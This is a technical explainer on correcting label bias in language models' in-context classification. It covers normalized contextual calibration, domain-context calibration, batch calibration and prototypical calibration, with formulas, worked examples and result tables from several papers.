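$$\frac{P^{\mathrm{norm}}(y \mid x, C)}{P^{\mathrm{norm}}(y \mid x_\varnothing, C)} = \left(\frac{P(y \mid x, C)}{P(y \mid x_\varnothing, C)}\right)^{1/n}$$

In the football example, suppose an empty input gives "Business" a probability of 0.02 and "Sports" 0.04, and the later tokens in "Business & Finance" are as predictable as before. Their probabilities cancel, so "Business & Finance" scores $(0.01/0.02)^{1/3}$, or about 0.79, while "Sports" scores 2.5.

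The right-hand side also shows why one can't leave out the normalization. The fraction in brackets is the score from ordinary contextual calibration applied to whole names. It is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If every token of a name is 1.4 times as likely after a real text as after an empty one, a two-token name scores about 2 and a sixty-token name scores nearly 600 million. Taking the $n$th root brings both back to 1.4. (The equation is exact for one content-free input. The researchers average over five, adding a single space and "Lorem ipsum" to the original trio.)

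They demonstrate the problem with a deliberately absurd label. The task is to rate the sentiment of an enthusiastic product review, and the options are five ordinary labels plus sixty words from the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. Llama 3.1 8B gave the following probabilities for the three labels that matter, where the right answer is "very positive":

| Method | "very positive" | "positive" | Dickens |
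|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.13 | 0.86 | about 0 |
| Length-normalized | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Contextual calibration, whole names | about 0 | about 0 | 0.99 |
| NCC | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The main test used eight datasets, five models and five demonstrations per prompt. Averaged over the datasets, NCC beat the next-best method by 6.9 to 8.8 points of macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

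| Dataset (classes) | Tokens per label | Raw | Length-normalized | Contextual calibration | NCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4) | 1.5 | 83.8 | 85.3 | 84.0 | 78.0 |
| SST-5 (5) | 1.4 | 42.3 | 38.6 | 23.9 | 38.2 |
| Yahoo (10) | 2.9 | 61.3 | 60.6 | 8.1 | 65.1 |
| DBpedia (14) | 1.6 | 83.4 | 80.0 | 1.0 | 92.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups (20) | 2.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 | 5.3 | 67.7 |
| TREC-50 (50) | 2.5 | 28.2 | 29.3 | 0.2 | 33.8 |
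| Banking77 (77) | 3.5 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 0.1 | 59.5 |
| CLINC150 (150) | 2.1 | 55.9 | 64.1 | 1.0 | 73.1 |

The near-zero scores come from applying the original method's division to whole names of unequal length. That method used only first tokens, so the scores don't contradict its good results on GPT-3.

NCC did worse than raw probabilities on AG News in four of the five models and on SST-5 in all five. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that only in these two datasets can five demonstrations show every label. The prompt can then give the model all the options, and the correction mostly adds error. In the other six datasets, five demonstrations leave at least half of the labels unseen, and raw probabilities are likely to favor the labels in the prompt. Part of NCC's gain there may come from removing that bias, which is unrelated to label length.

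The results without demonstrations suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The prompt gives no label an advantage there, yet NCC still raised the average for Llama 3.1 8B from 30.6 to 46.7. Length normalization on its own lowered it to 24.9, so neither half of the method works well alone. The method of estimating the prior matters less once normalization is in place. With five demonstrations, adding normalization to two later corrections, domain-context and batch calibration, gave averages of 65.6 and 65.9, against 63.5 for NCC.

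NCC also works for multiple-choice questions when the prompt doesn't list the options and the model scores each answer as a continuation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average over three such datasets rose from 43.9 with raw probabilities to 51.9 with NCC, and NCC had the best average for all five models. Its advantage over plain length normalization was smaller on these datasets, between 1.4 and 5.7 points. Each question has its own answers, so the correction has no majority or recency bias between fixed labels to remove.

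A small set of labels can still be renamed to single tokens, for example "great" for "very positive". On SST-5, NCC did about equally well with the original names and with one-token replacements. Renaming is hardly possible for Banking77, where labels such as "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate" differ in ways no single word would capture.

NCC requires the probability of every token in every label. Models that run locally provide this, but some commercial interfaces return only the twenty most likely tokens at each position. Unlikely labels, whose priors the method also requires, will often be missing.

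## Correcting with random words from the task: domain-context calibration

Contextual calibration misses any bias that comes from the vocabulary of the texts, because an empty input contains none of their words. Fei and colleagues found a large bias of this kind in GPT-J on TweetEval-hate, a set of tweets labelled "hate" if they attack immigrants or women and "neutral" if they don't. The model favoured neither label when the input was a string of random English words, but gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when the words were drawn at random from the tweets themselves. The two classes are nearly equally common in the dataset, so this bias doesn't help classify the tweets.

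### Measuring domain-label bias

The measure of domain-label bias compares the two strings directly. With $x_{\mathrm{Eng}}$ for the random English words and $x_{\mathrm{id}}$ for the random words from the task,

$$\mathrm{bias} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{L}} \left| P_M(y \mid x_{\mathrm{Eng}}) - P_M(y \mid x_{\mathrm{id}}) \right|$$

Both strings are as long as an average text in the dataset. If "no preference" means 0.5 for each label, the bias on TweetEval-hate is

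$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.5 - 0.95| + |0.5 - 0.05|\right) = 0.45$$

The measure is meant to isolate the effect of vocabulary, since the label names and the rest of the prompt are the same for both strings. But it can miss a bias when a label's probability is already near its maximum. If random English words had given "hate" a probability of 0.98, words from the tweets could have raised it by only 0.02, however strongly they were associated with hate.

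Across 24 datasets, the bias was largest for detection tasks such as finding hate speech, irony or offensive language. It was smallest for natural language inference, where the model decides whether one passage implies another. Among sentiment tasks, it was small for film reviews but much larger for financial news and lines of poetry. The values were highly correlated across GPT-J and four sizes of GPT-3, which suggests that these models learned similar associations between words and labels.

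On the datasets with the most domain-label bias, GPT-J rarely did better than random guessing, whichever demonstrations were in the prompt. Contextual calibration often made its performance worse.

### The algorithm

Fei and colleagues' correction, domain-context calibration, replaces the empty input with random words from the task:

1. Pool all the words from a sample of unlabelled task texts.
2. Draw as many words from the pool as an average text contains, and put them in the prompt where the test input would go.
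3. Read off the label probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 20 random strings, and average the label probabilities. This average is the estimated label prior.
5. For each real input, divide every label's probability by its prior and choose the label with the largest quotient.

With $r_j$ for the $j$-th random string and $M = 20$, the prior and the prediction are

$$\bar P(y \mid C) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} P(y \mid r_j, C), \qquad \hat y = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{L}} \frac{P(y \mid x, C)}{\bar P(y \mid C)}$$

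Domain-context calibration divides by the prior, as contextual calibration does, and differs only in how it estimates that prior. Zhou and colleagues list the method as subtracting the prior, which gives the same answers as dividing when there are two labels but not always when there are more. A random string has the task's vocabulary but little meaning, and usually mixes words from all the classes.

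Suppose GPT-J gives a post a probability of 0.90 for "hate" and 0.10 for "neutral", and the prior is 0.95 and 0.05. Dividing each probability by its prior gives a score of about 0.95 for "hate" and 2 for "neutral", so the corrected answer is "neutral". The model gives random words from the same tweets a higher probability of "hate" than it gives this post, so the post looks less hateful than its vocabulary alone would suggest.

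With such a lopsided prior, small errors in the estimate have large effects. If the prior for "neutral" were 0.03 instead of 0.05, its score would be 3.3 instead of 2. Averaging over many strings reduces this error. In tests with GPT-J on four datasets, 20 strings and a pool of 50 unlabelled texts were each enough for stable results.

Fei and colleagues drew their random words from the whole unlabelled test set. Reif and Schwartz, who later tried the method on newer models, also used test texts. Someone who classifies texts as they arrive would need to collect a small sample first.

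The method needs 20 extra runs per prompt, compared with three for contextual calibration. If each input gets its own demonstrations, every prediction takes 21 runs. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* makes this objection to all methods that estimate the prior by repeated sampling.

### Results on GPT-J and GPT-3

The main experiment used eight demonstrations per prompt, five random draws of demonstrations and no task instructions. GPT-J ran on all 24 datasets. GPT-3 ran on twelve of them, with at most 500 test texts each, to save money. The score was Macro-F1. Averaging GPT-J's scores by type of task gives:

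| Task type (datasets) | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment and topic (10) | 64.0 | 67.5 | 72.2 |
| Natural language inference (4) | 31.8 | 35.2 | 43.0 |
| Detection (10) | 40.6 | 38.8 | 52.4 |
| All (24) | 48.9 | 50.1 | 59.1 |

Domain-context calibration beat the uncorrected model on 23 of 24 datasets and tied on the other. Contextual calibration lowered the score on twelve of the 24, including seven of the ten detection tasks. For GPT-3, the average score over twelve datasets was 56.7 uncorrected, 58.6 with contextual calibration and 64.3 with domain-context calibration. Domain-context calibration lowered GPT-3's score on only one of these twelve datasets, CB, by 2.6 points.

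With domain-context calibration, scores also depended less on which demonstrations the prompt contained. GPT-J's standard deviation across draws fell on 20 of the 24 datasets, and on one hate-speech dataset it fell from 16.1 points to 2.5.

Fei and colleagues report average improvements of 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3. These can't be percentage points, because the averages rose by only 10.2 and 7.6 points. As relative gains, those rises are 21% and 13%, which roughly matches the reported figure for GPT-J but not for GPT-3. Averaging the relative gains of the individual datasets gives 28% for GPT-J, which is too high, and 17% for GPT-3, which is close.

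The gain of "up to 37% in Macro-F1" in the paper's abstract is probably a relative gain averaged over the third of the datasets with the most domain-label bias. It can't be in points either, because the largest gain on any single dataset was 28.4 points, for GPT-J on TweetEval-hate (from 32.8 to 61.2).

Macro-F1 exaggerates some of these gains. On a test set with two equally common classes, always giving the same label scores 33.3 (an F1 of 66.7 for one class and 0 for the other), while random guessing scores 50, although both have 50% accuracy. A correction can therefore gain nearly 17 points by spreading the answers more evenly between the classes, without helping the model tell them apart.

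This probably explains much of the gain on natural language inference, which is nearly as large as the gain on detection even though the inference tasks have the least domain-label bias. On RTE, GPT-J went from 43.1 to 50.3, which is about what guessing would score. The TweetEval-hate result is more convincing because 61.2 is clearly above 50.

### The three tweet tasks

Fei and colleagues looked more closely at three detection tasks with a large domain-label bias, in which the model has to find hateful, ironic or offensive tweets. These are the average Macro-F1 scores with eight demonstrations, for GPT-3 and for text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of it:

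| Model | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no instruction | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-3, with instruction | 47.7 | 54.6 | 68.6 |
| text-davinci-002, no instruction | 58.5 | 57.3 | 71.9 |
| text-davinci-002, with instruction | 64.1 | 56.7 | 68.1 |

Instruction tuning didn't remove the need for a correction. Even with an instruction that explained the labels, text-davinci-002 gained 4.0 points from domain-context calibration, though it lost 7.4 from contextual calibration. Adding the instruction raised the model's uncorrected score but lowered its score with domain-context calibration from 71.9, its best result, to 68.1. One possible reason is that the instruction had already reduced the bias. With only three tasks and five draws, the drop could also be partly noise.

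More demonstrations didn't solve the problem. GPT-3 scored 51.5 with none, 47.4 with eight and 48.0 with sixteen, while domain-context calibration raised these scores to 61.4, 61.8 and 63.1. Contextual calibration was especially harmful to GPT-J without demonstrations, lowering its average score from 56.0 to 30.9. Fei and colleagues also tested GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The larger models weren't reliably better on these tasks, either uncorrected or with contextual calibration, but domain-context calibration raised scores at every size.

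The bias also affects RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model that predicts a missing word from the text on both sides of it instead of generating text from left to right. With no demonstrations in the prompt, its average Macro-F1 over the 24 datasets was 37.5 without calibration, 38.1 with contextual calibration and 48.8 with domain-context calibration.

### Which change makes the difference

Domain-context calibration differs from contextual calibration in three ways, and Fei and colleagues tested them one at a time with GPT-J.

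"Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning" first replaced "N/A" with a single random English word, which raised the average score because "N/A" isn't neutral. Part of this gain may come from averaging, if this test used 20 random words as the full method does. The paper also treats contextual calibration as using one dummy input, although the original version averages three, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to contextual calibration.

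Next, they used more random English words, up to the length of an average text, and the score rose again. To check that length was the reason, they took the longest and shortest 10% of texts from all the datasets. Long texts did better with long random strings, and short texts with short ones. Perhaps the last demonstration affects the label more when only a short dummy input separates it from the answer than when a long text does. If a task's texts vary widely in length, it may be worth estimating separate priors for short and long texts.

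Finally, they drew the words from the task instead of from English in general. This gave another large improvement and is the only one of the three changes that addresses domain-label bias. On TweetEval-hate, GPT-J still labelled most tweets "hate" after a correction with random English words, even when the strings were long. With words from the tweets, its predictions became more balanced as the strings grew longer. A few words were not enough, presumably because they don't represent the tweets' vocabulary well.

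### Changing the label names instead

Domain-label bias depends on the label names, so choosing names unrelated to the task's vocabulary might also avoid it. Fei and colleagues replaced "neutral" and "hate" with "favor" and "against", and also with "X" and "Y". With either pair, random English words worked about as well for calibration as random words from the tweets, which indicates that the domain-label bias was gone. Without correction, GPT-J also did better with these names than with "neutral" and "hate".

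After domain-context calibration, however, "neutral" and "hate" gave the best results. The association between "hate" and the vocabulary of the tweets causes the bias, but the model also needs the word's meaning to do the task well. Replacing the label name discards both the association and the meaning, while calibration removes only the general preference for a label and keeps the differences between tweets. Surprisingly, "favor" and "against" did worse after calibration than the meaningless "X" and "Y". The test covered three pairs of label names on one dataset, so it is weak evidence about label names in general.

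### When random words give the wrong prior

Random words can be a poor dummy input for tasks that compare two texts. Zhou and colleagues found that domain-context calibration failed on QNLI with PaLM 2-S, as contextual calibration had. They suspect that a random string, such as "that What old rubisco's the did Which?", can appear related to the other text in the prompt. But one random string usually doesn't answer or imply another, so a model may instead reasonably give "entailment" a low probability. The prior for that label will then be too low, and the correction will push real pairs towards it.

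A second difficulty is that a task's vocabulary can be real evidence about its classes. The words in a hospital's records may be associated with "sick" because most of the patients are sick, and a classifier should then favor "sick" when a record is ambiguous. In TweetEval-hate, the two classes are about equally common and share much of their vocabulary, so the same kind of preference is an error. Fei and colleagues suggest that hard test examples, such as harmless posts that look hateful, may cause some of the domain-label bias they measured.

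Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, write out what a complete correction would contain. With an asterisk for the true probabilities of the task,

$$P^*(y \mid x) \propto P_M(y \mid x, C) \cdot \frac{P^*(x \mid y)}{P_M(x \mid y, C)} \cdot \frac{P^*(y)}{P_M(y \mid C)}$$

Domain-context calibration estimates only $P_M(y \mid C)$, the label prior in the last denominator. It leaves out $P^*(y)$, how common each class really is, and the middle factor, which accounts for the model being wrong about what texts of each class look like.

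As with contextual calibration, anyone who knows the class frequencies can restore $P^*(y)$ by multiplying each corrected score by its class's frequency. Suppose the post with a 0.90 probability of "hate" comes from a queue of reported posts, 90% of which are hateful. Its corrected scores were 0.95 for "hate" and 2 for "neutral". Multiplying them by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.85 and 0.20, so the answer changes back to "hate". The probability threshold for answering "hate" falls from 0.95 to 0.68.

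Even this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a sample that is 90% hateful also yields mostly hateful words. Suppose an unbiased model gives "hate" a probability of 0.5 for random words from a balanced sample and 0.8 for random words from this queue. The correction would raise the threshold for "hate" to 0.8, even though the model needed no correction. Drawing equal numbers of words from each class would avoid this but requires labelled texts.

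Random words can also underestimate a bias. In Guo and Yuan's 45 conditions where a model gave nearly every input the same label, domain-context calibration repaired 16. Contextual calibration also repaired 16, and 15 of these were the same conditions. In the failures of contextual calibration, they found that dummy inputs often showed much less bias than real ones. For example, if the average separation is 5 on real texts and 2 on the dummy input, subtracting 2 still leaves an average of 3, and nearly every answer stays the same. In the most extreme conditions, contextual calibration never worked when the separation on the dummy input was less than 55% of the average on real texts, and it worked in four out of five when it was at least 80%. Random words from the task probably underestimated the bias in the same way, since they repaired almost the same conditions.

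## Correcting with the average over the test inputs: batch calibration

Dummy inputs such as "N/A" or random words can give a wrong estimate of how strongly a prompt biases the model towards a label on real texts. Batch calibration, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead averages the model's label scores over the real, unlabelled texts that need classifying, and treats that average as the bias to remove.

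Real texts have the task's vocabulary and a natural length, so the average reflects domain-label bias. In tasks that compare two texts, real pairs also avoid the false match created by putting "N/A" in both slots. But the average also depends on the texts' content. If most of the reviews in a batch are favourable, even an unbiased classifier will give Positive an average probability above 0.5, and batch calibration will wrongly remove the excess.

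### The algorithm

1. Run the same prompt on each of the $M$ test inputs in a batch, and record the score of every label.
2. Average each label's scores over the batch.
3. For each input, subtract every label's average from its score.
4. Answer with the label that has the largest result.

With $s(y, x)$ for the score of label $y$ on input $x$, usually a log-probability,

$$\bar s(y) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} s(y, x_i), \qquad \hat y_i = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{L}} \left[ s(y, x_i) - \bar s(y) \right]$$

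Batch calibration needs no extra runs, because the model has to process the test inputs anyway. However, it requires many inputs that share a prompt. If each input gets its own demonstrations, the average mixes the biases of many prompts, and the correction can remove only the bias they share.

Each answer also depends on the other texts in the batch. In a batch of one, the average equals the text's own scores, so every label ends up with a score of zero. In a batch of two reviews with different scores, one always comes out Positive and the other Negative, even if both are favourable. The problem is milder in larger batches, but a batch made up entirely of favourable reviews will still get at least one Negative unless all the scores are equal, because some scores must lie below the average.

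When texts arrive a few at a time, Zhou and colleagues suggest a running estimate. If $\bar s_n(y)$ is the estimate after $n$ mini-batches and $\hat s_{n+1}(y)$ is the average within the next one, then

$$\bar s_{n+1}(y) = \frac{n}{n+1}\, \bar s_n(y) + \frac{1}{n+1}\, \hat s_{n+1}(y)$$

For example, if three mini-batches have average scores of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.71 for Positive, the estimate goes from 0.70 to 0.65 to 0.67. The formula gives every mini-batch the same weight, so the estimate matches the plain average over all the inputs only if the mini-batches are the same size.

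The earliest texts get the roughest correction, so the same review could get one label in the first mini-batch and another in the tenth. If a file is sorted with all the favourable reviews first, the early estimates will be far too high for Positive even if the whole file is balanced, so it is worth shuffling the texts beforehand.

### Averaging probabilities or log-probabilities

Zhou and colleagues describe the correction as dividing each label's probability by its average, and say that this is equivalent to shifting the log-probability by its mean. The two are not equivalent. Dividing by the average probability means subtracting the *logarithm of the average*,

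$$\log \left( \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} P(y \mid x_i, C) \right)$$

whereas the other version subtracts the *average of the logarithms*,

$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \log P(y \mid x_i, C)$$

The average of the logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average unless all the probabilities are equal. The gap usually differs from label to label, so the two versions can give different answers.

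The six invented reviews from earlier show the difference. The model gives Positive a probability of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.73 on the favourable reviews, and 0.64, 0.58 and 0.30 on the hostile ones. The average is 0.675, so dividing by the average probabilities sets the threshold at 0.675. The other version averages the log-odds, which are 2.94, 1.73, 0.99, 0.58, 0.32 and −0.85. Their average is 0.954, which puts the threshold at a probability of about 0.72. Any threshold between 0.64 and 0.73 classifies all six reviews correctly, so both versions get 6/6, compared with 5/6 for contextual calibration.

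The log version only just succeeds, and one very confident prediction would make it fail. If the first review had a probability of 0.999 instead of 0.95, the average probability would rise only from 0.675 to 0.683. But the average log-odds would rise enough to move the threshold to 0.83, and the favourable review at 0.73 would be classified as Negative.

Averaging log-odds works better than averaging probabilities when the prompt adds the same amount to every text's log-odds. Suppose an unbiased model would give favourable reviews log-odds of 2 and hostile ones −2, and the prompt adds 3 to both. In a balanced batch, the resulting log-odds of 5 and 1 average to 3, which is exactly the bias. The corresponding probabilities, 0.993 and 0.731, average to 0.862, or log-odds of 1.83, so dividing by the average probabilities leaves more than a third of the bias.

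The experiments in *Batch Calibration* probably use the log version. Its appendix refers to a "correction log-probability term", computed once over the whole test set, but doesn't specify whether the averaging comes before or after the logarithm. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025), which compares methods for making prompts more robust, writes batch calibration as subtracting the mean log-probability.

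Zhou and colleagues also averaged log-probabilities when they implemented contextual and domain-context calibration. The original versions of both methods average probabilities, so they might have scored slightly differently.

### Rotating and shifting the boundary

With two classes, one can plot each text as a point, with the score $p_0$ of one label on one axis and the score $p_1$ of the other on the second. The uncorrected classifier separates the classes along the line $p_0 = p_1$. With $\hat p_0$ and $\hat p_1$ for the estimated prior, contextual calibration moves this line to

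$$p_0 = \frac{\hat p_0}{\hat p_1}\, p_1$$

The new line still passes through the origin but has a different slope, so the correction rotates the boundary. Subtracting the prior gives

$$p_0 = p_1 + (\hat p_0 - \hat p_1)$$

which is parallel to the original line, so the correction shifts the boundary. Zhou and colleagues describe both domain-context and batch calibration as shifts. (In its original form, which divides by the prior, domain-context calibration is a rotation.)

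With two labels, the choice between dividing by the prior and subtracting it matters only for raw probabilities, which don't sum to one because other words take a varying share. Suppose the prior is 0.30 for Positive and 0.20 for Negative, and on one text the labels get only 0.06 and 0.03. Division gives scores of 0.20 and 0.15, so the prediction is Positive. Subtraction gives −0.24 and −0.17, so the prediction is Negative, even though the ratio of Positive to Negative is higher for this text than in the prior. Subtraction distorts the result when the label names get little probability.

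On a logarithmic scale, the contrast disappears. The logarithm of the rotated boundary is

$$\log p_0 - \log p_1 = \log \hat p_0 - \log \hat p_1$$

which is again a shift. This is why Guo and Yuan could treat such corrections as different choices of one threshold on the log-odds.

### Prototypical calibration: fitting a curved boundary

Prototypical calibration also uses unlabelled texts, but can bend the boundary. Han, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, start from the idea that the model's outputs for each class form a cluster. Even if a biased model gives every review a high score for Positive, favourable and hostile reviews may still form two separate clusters. The method finds the clusters and then works out which label belongs to which:

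1. Collect some unlabelled texts from the task, and record each text's log-probabilities for the $N$ labels as a vector $v$.
2. Fit a mixture of $N$ Gaussian distributions to these vectors. The expectation-maximization algorithm does this by alternately estimating which cluster each text belongs to and updating the clusters.
3. Match clusters to labels one to one, so that the sum of each cluster's average log-probability for its own label is as large as possible.
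4. Repeat the fit from 100 random starting points and keep the one with the highest matching score.
5. Give each test input the label of the cluster under which its vector is most likely.

The mixture has the form

$$P(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \alpha_n\, \mathcal{N}(v;\, \mu_n, \Sigma_n)$$

where $\mu_n$ is the centre of cluster $n$, $\Sigma_n$ is its covariance matrix, which describes its size and shape, and $\alpha_n$ is its share of the texts. The last step ignores $\alpha_n$, because the classes may have different shares in the test set.

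A curved boundary can account for how widely each class is spread. To simplify, suppose the method fits only the log-odds, and that hostile reviews are centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and favourable ones on 5 with a standard deviation of 2. The midpoint is 3, but the fitted boundary is about 2.1, which is sensible because it is closer to the tight cluster. But the fit also produces a second boundary at about −0.6. Below it, the wide Gaussian is again more likely, so the method labels the most hostile reviews Positive, a mistake that a single threshold can't make.

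The Gaussian mixture also has many more parameters to estimate than batch calibration, which needs one average per label. With unrestricted covariance matrices, the mixture has 11 free parameters for two labels, 29 for three and 1,679 for fourteen. Zhou and colleagues plotted the decision boundaries for PaLM 2-S and found that prototypical calibration worked on SST-2 but failed to capture the two classes on QNLI. They conclude that its curved boundaries tend to overfit, and suspect that the problem is worse with more classes.

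The results in the original paper are better than this suggests. Han and colleagues tested five models, from a 0.8-billion-parameter GPT-2 to the 176-billion-parameter Bloom, on nine datasets. On average, prototypical calibration beat the uncorrected models by 13 points and beat contextual calibration by 6. With four demonstrations, GPT-J's average accuracy was 68.0% uncorrected, 72.9% with contextual calibration and 77.3% with prototypical calibration.

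Those results don't support the suspicion about many classes, either. On DBPedia, which has fourteen classes, prototypical calibration beat the uncorrected model in 11 of the 12 settings reported for GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Bloom. The exception was Bloom with eight demonstrations, where it scored 3.3 points lower. *Batch Calibration* doesn't test the suspicion properly, because it evaluates prototypical calibration only on language tasks with two or three classes.

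The type of task may explain the disagreement better. Most of the datasets that Han and colleagues used involve classifying the sentiment or topic of a single text, where scores for different classes are often far apart. Most of those in *Batch Calibration* involve comparing two or more texts. Even in Han and colleagues' tests, prototypical calibration failed for GPT-2-XL on RTE, an entailment task, because the method relies on finding distinct clusters and the model's outputs barely separated the classes.

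### Results on PaLM 2

Zhou and colleagues compared all four corrections on thirteen tasks, with one demonstration per class and five random draws of demonstrations. The average accuracies were:

| Model | Uncorrected | Contextual | Domain-context | Prototypical | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 66.20 | 62.39 | 64.98 | 67.65 | 74.41 |
| PaLM 2-L | 75.16 | 77.83 | 76.89 | 76.13 | 81.09 |

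Batch calibration had the best average for both models, with gains of 8.2 and 5.9 points over no correction. The gains varied a good deal between tasks:

| Task (classes) | PaLM 2-S, uncorrected | PaLM 2-S, batch | PaLM 2-L, uncorrected | PaLM 2-L, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (2) | 93.62 | 95.44 | 93.16 | 95.78 |
| MNLI (3) | 68.52 | 75.12 | 72.77 | 81.34 |
| QNLI (2) | 81.20 | 82.45 | 64.68 | 87.90 |
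| MRPC (2) | 66.42 | 70.05 | 73.19 | 70.39 |
| QQP (2) | 63.91 | 71.48 | 82.57 | 79.56 |
| BoolQ (2) | 83.99 | 87.83 | 90.02 | 90.10 |
| CB (3) | 45.71 | 78.21 | 92.86 | 93.21 |
| COPA (2) | 96.40 | 96.40 | 98.60 | 97.00 |
| RTE (2) | 80.94 | 83.47 | 75.09 | 85.42 |
| WiC (2) | 50.69 | 61.10 | 51.35 | 64.83 |
| ANLI, round 1 (3) | 46.24 | 59.82 | 63.06 | 75.00 |
| ANLI, round 2 (3) | 40.44 | 50.16 | 58.40 | 67.30 |
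| ANLI, round 3 (3) | 42.53 | 55.75 | 61.35 | 66.38 |

CB has only 56 test examples but accounts for almost a third of the total gain on PaLM 2-S. Without it, the average gain is 6.2 points. The improvement on WiC, where the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is more informative. PaLM 2-L was barely above chance on WiC before the correction and reached 64.83% after it, so its scores already contained information about the correct label, but the decision threshold was badly placed.

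*Batch Calibration* says that the method consistently outperforms uncorrected prompting, but PaLM 2-L lost 2.8 points of accuracy on MRPC, 3.0 on QQP and 1.6 on COPA. The COPA loss is small for a test set of 100 questions. On QQP, which has more than 40,000 question pairs, all four corrections lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy.

Prototypical calibration was much less stable. On BoolQ, it lowered PaLM 2-L's average accuracy from 90.02% to 64.40%, with a standard deviation of 22.4 points across draws. Some of the fits must have failed badly, perhaps because the clusters didn't correspond to Yes and No or were matched to the wrong labels.

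Batch calibration helped less when the prompt had no demonstrations. In a single run of PaLM 2-S on each task, it raised average accuracy only from 63.03% to 64.09%, though the other three corrections lowered it to between 52% and 60%.

Batch calibration compensates better for a poor choice of label names than for a poor template. Zhou and colleagues tried ten pairs of label names on RTE with PaLM 2-S, from "yes" and "no" to emoji such as a tick and a cross. Uncorrected accuracy averaged 71.4% and ranged from 65.3% to 81.2%. Calibration raised the average to 81.2%, and the three emoji pairs gained 14 to 19 points each. Nine of the ten pairs scored at least 78% after calibration, but "great" and "terrible" rose only from 69.0% to 70.0%.

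Across ten templates that kept "yes" and "no" as the labels, batch calibration raised accuracy for six, left it unchanged for two and lowered it for two. Average accuracy rose from 81.7% to 83.8%, but the gap between the best and worst templates stayed above 7 points, probably because some templates make the model worse at telling the classes apart.

### How many inputs the average needs

Zhou and colleagues report that batch calibration performs strongly on PaLM 2-S with about ten unlabelled inputs, whereas prototypical calibration needs more than 500 before its results become stable. Han and colleagues, however, found that prototypical calibration needed only a handful of unlabelled texts to beat contextual calibration on three two-class datasets.

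The main results for batch calibration use the average over each complete test set, from 56 texts in CB to 40,430 in QQP. They therefore show how the method performs when all the texts are available before the first answer is due.

Ten texts are enough to estimate a large bias, but their class mix will often be uneven by chance. If two classes are equally common, ten random texts split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about 34% of the time. An uneven mix does no harm if the classes' scores are so far apart that the threshold stays in the gap between them. It matters more when the scores overlap or when there are too many classes for ten texts to include. If more unlabelled texts are available, there is little reason not to use them.

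### Learning the strength of the correction

With some labelled examples, one can also adjust how much of the average to subtract. Zhou and colleagues call this version BCL, for batch calibration layer. It adds a single parameter $\gamma$, the strength:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{L}} \left[ s(y, x) - \gamma\, \bar s(y) \right]$$

A strength of 0 leaves the model uncorrected, and 1 gives ordinary batch calibration. The method tries values between −5 and 5 and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on the labelled examples.

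With two labels, adjusting the strength is almost the same as choosing the threshold freely. In the six-review example, the average log-odds are 0.954, so a strength of 0.5 sets the threshold at 0.477 on the log-odds scale, or a probability of 0.62. Strengths from −5 to 5 cover every probability threshold from 0.008 to 0.992. But if the average log-odds are near zero, even a strength of 5 hardly moves the threshold. With more labels, the strength only scales the whole correction up or down, so it can't fix an average that is too high for one label and right for the rest.

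On the thirteen tasks with PaLM 2-S, the learned strength raised average accuracy from 74.3% to 75.3%. Accuracy rose on six tasks, stayed the same on two and fell on five. CB gained 8.9 points and MRPC 5.7, and without these two tasks the average would have fallen by about 0.1 points. The test used 128 labelled examples per class, so a two-class task needed 256. That is a lot of labelled data for few-shot prompting, and the one-point average gain seems too small to justify it.

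### When one class is more common

Batch calibration assumes that the evidence in the batch balances out, which usually requires each class to be about equally common. The following six reviews break this assumption. Five are favourable and one is hostile:

| True label | P(Positive) | Uncorrected | Average probability (threshold 0.752) | Average log-odds (threshold 0.799) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
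| Positive | 0.95 | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Positive | 0.90 | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Positive | 0.85 | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Positive | 0.78 | Positive | Positive | Negative (wrong) |
| Positive | 0.73 | Positive | Negative (wrong) | Negative (wrong) |
| Negative | 0.30 | Negative | Negative | Negative |

The model needed no correction here. Batch calibration introduces one error with averaged probabilities and two with averaged log-odds.

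The size of the problem depends on how skewed the batch is. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average log-odds of favourable and hostile reviews, and a share $f$ of the batch is favourable, the threshold is

$$c = f \mu_+ + (1 - f)\, \mu_-$$

In a balanced batch, the batch average is halfway between the averages of the two classes. In a batch that is 90% favourable, it is 90% of the way from the unfavourable average to the favourable one, so many favourable reviews fall below it. Suppose the two class averages are 4 apart and the log-odds in each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Batch calibration then mislabels about 2% of the reviews in the balanced batch. In the skewed batch, it mislabels about 34% of the favourable reviews, which is about 31 of every 100 reviews in the batch.

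Seleznyov and colleagues tested the effect of skew on 52 tasks with eight open models. They removed texts until the most common class made up 90% of each task, then ranked five methods by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the agreement between predicted and true labels and treats all classes alike. On the original tasks, batch calibration had an average rank of 2.6 (1 is best), ahead of plain few-shot prompting at 2.9. On the skewed tasks, batch calibration fell to 3.2, with no other method ranking worse, while plain prompting improved to 2.7.

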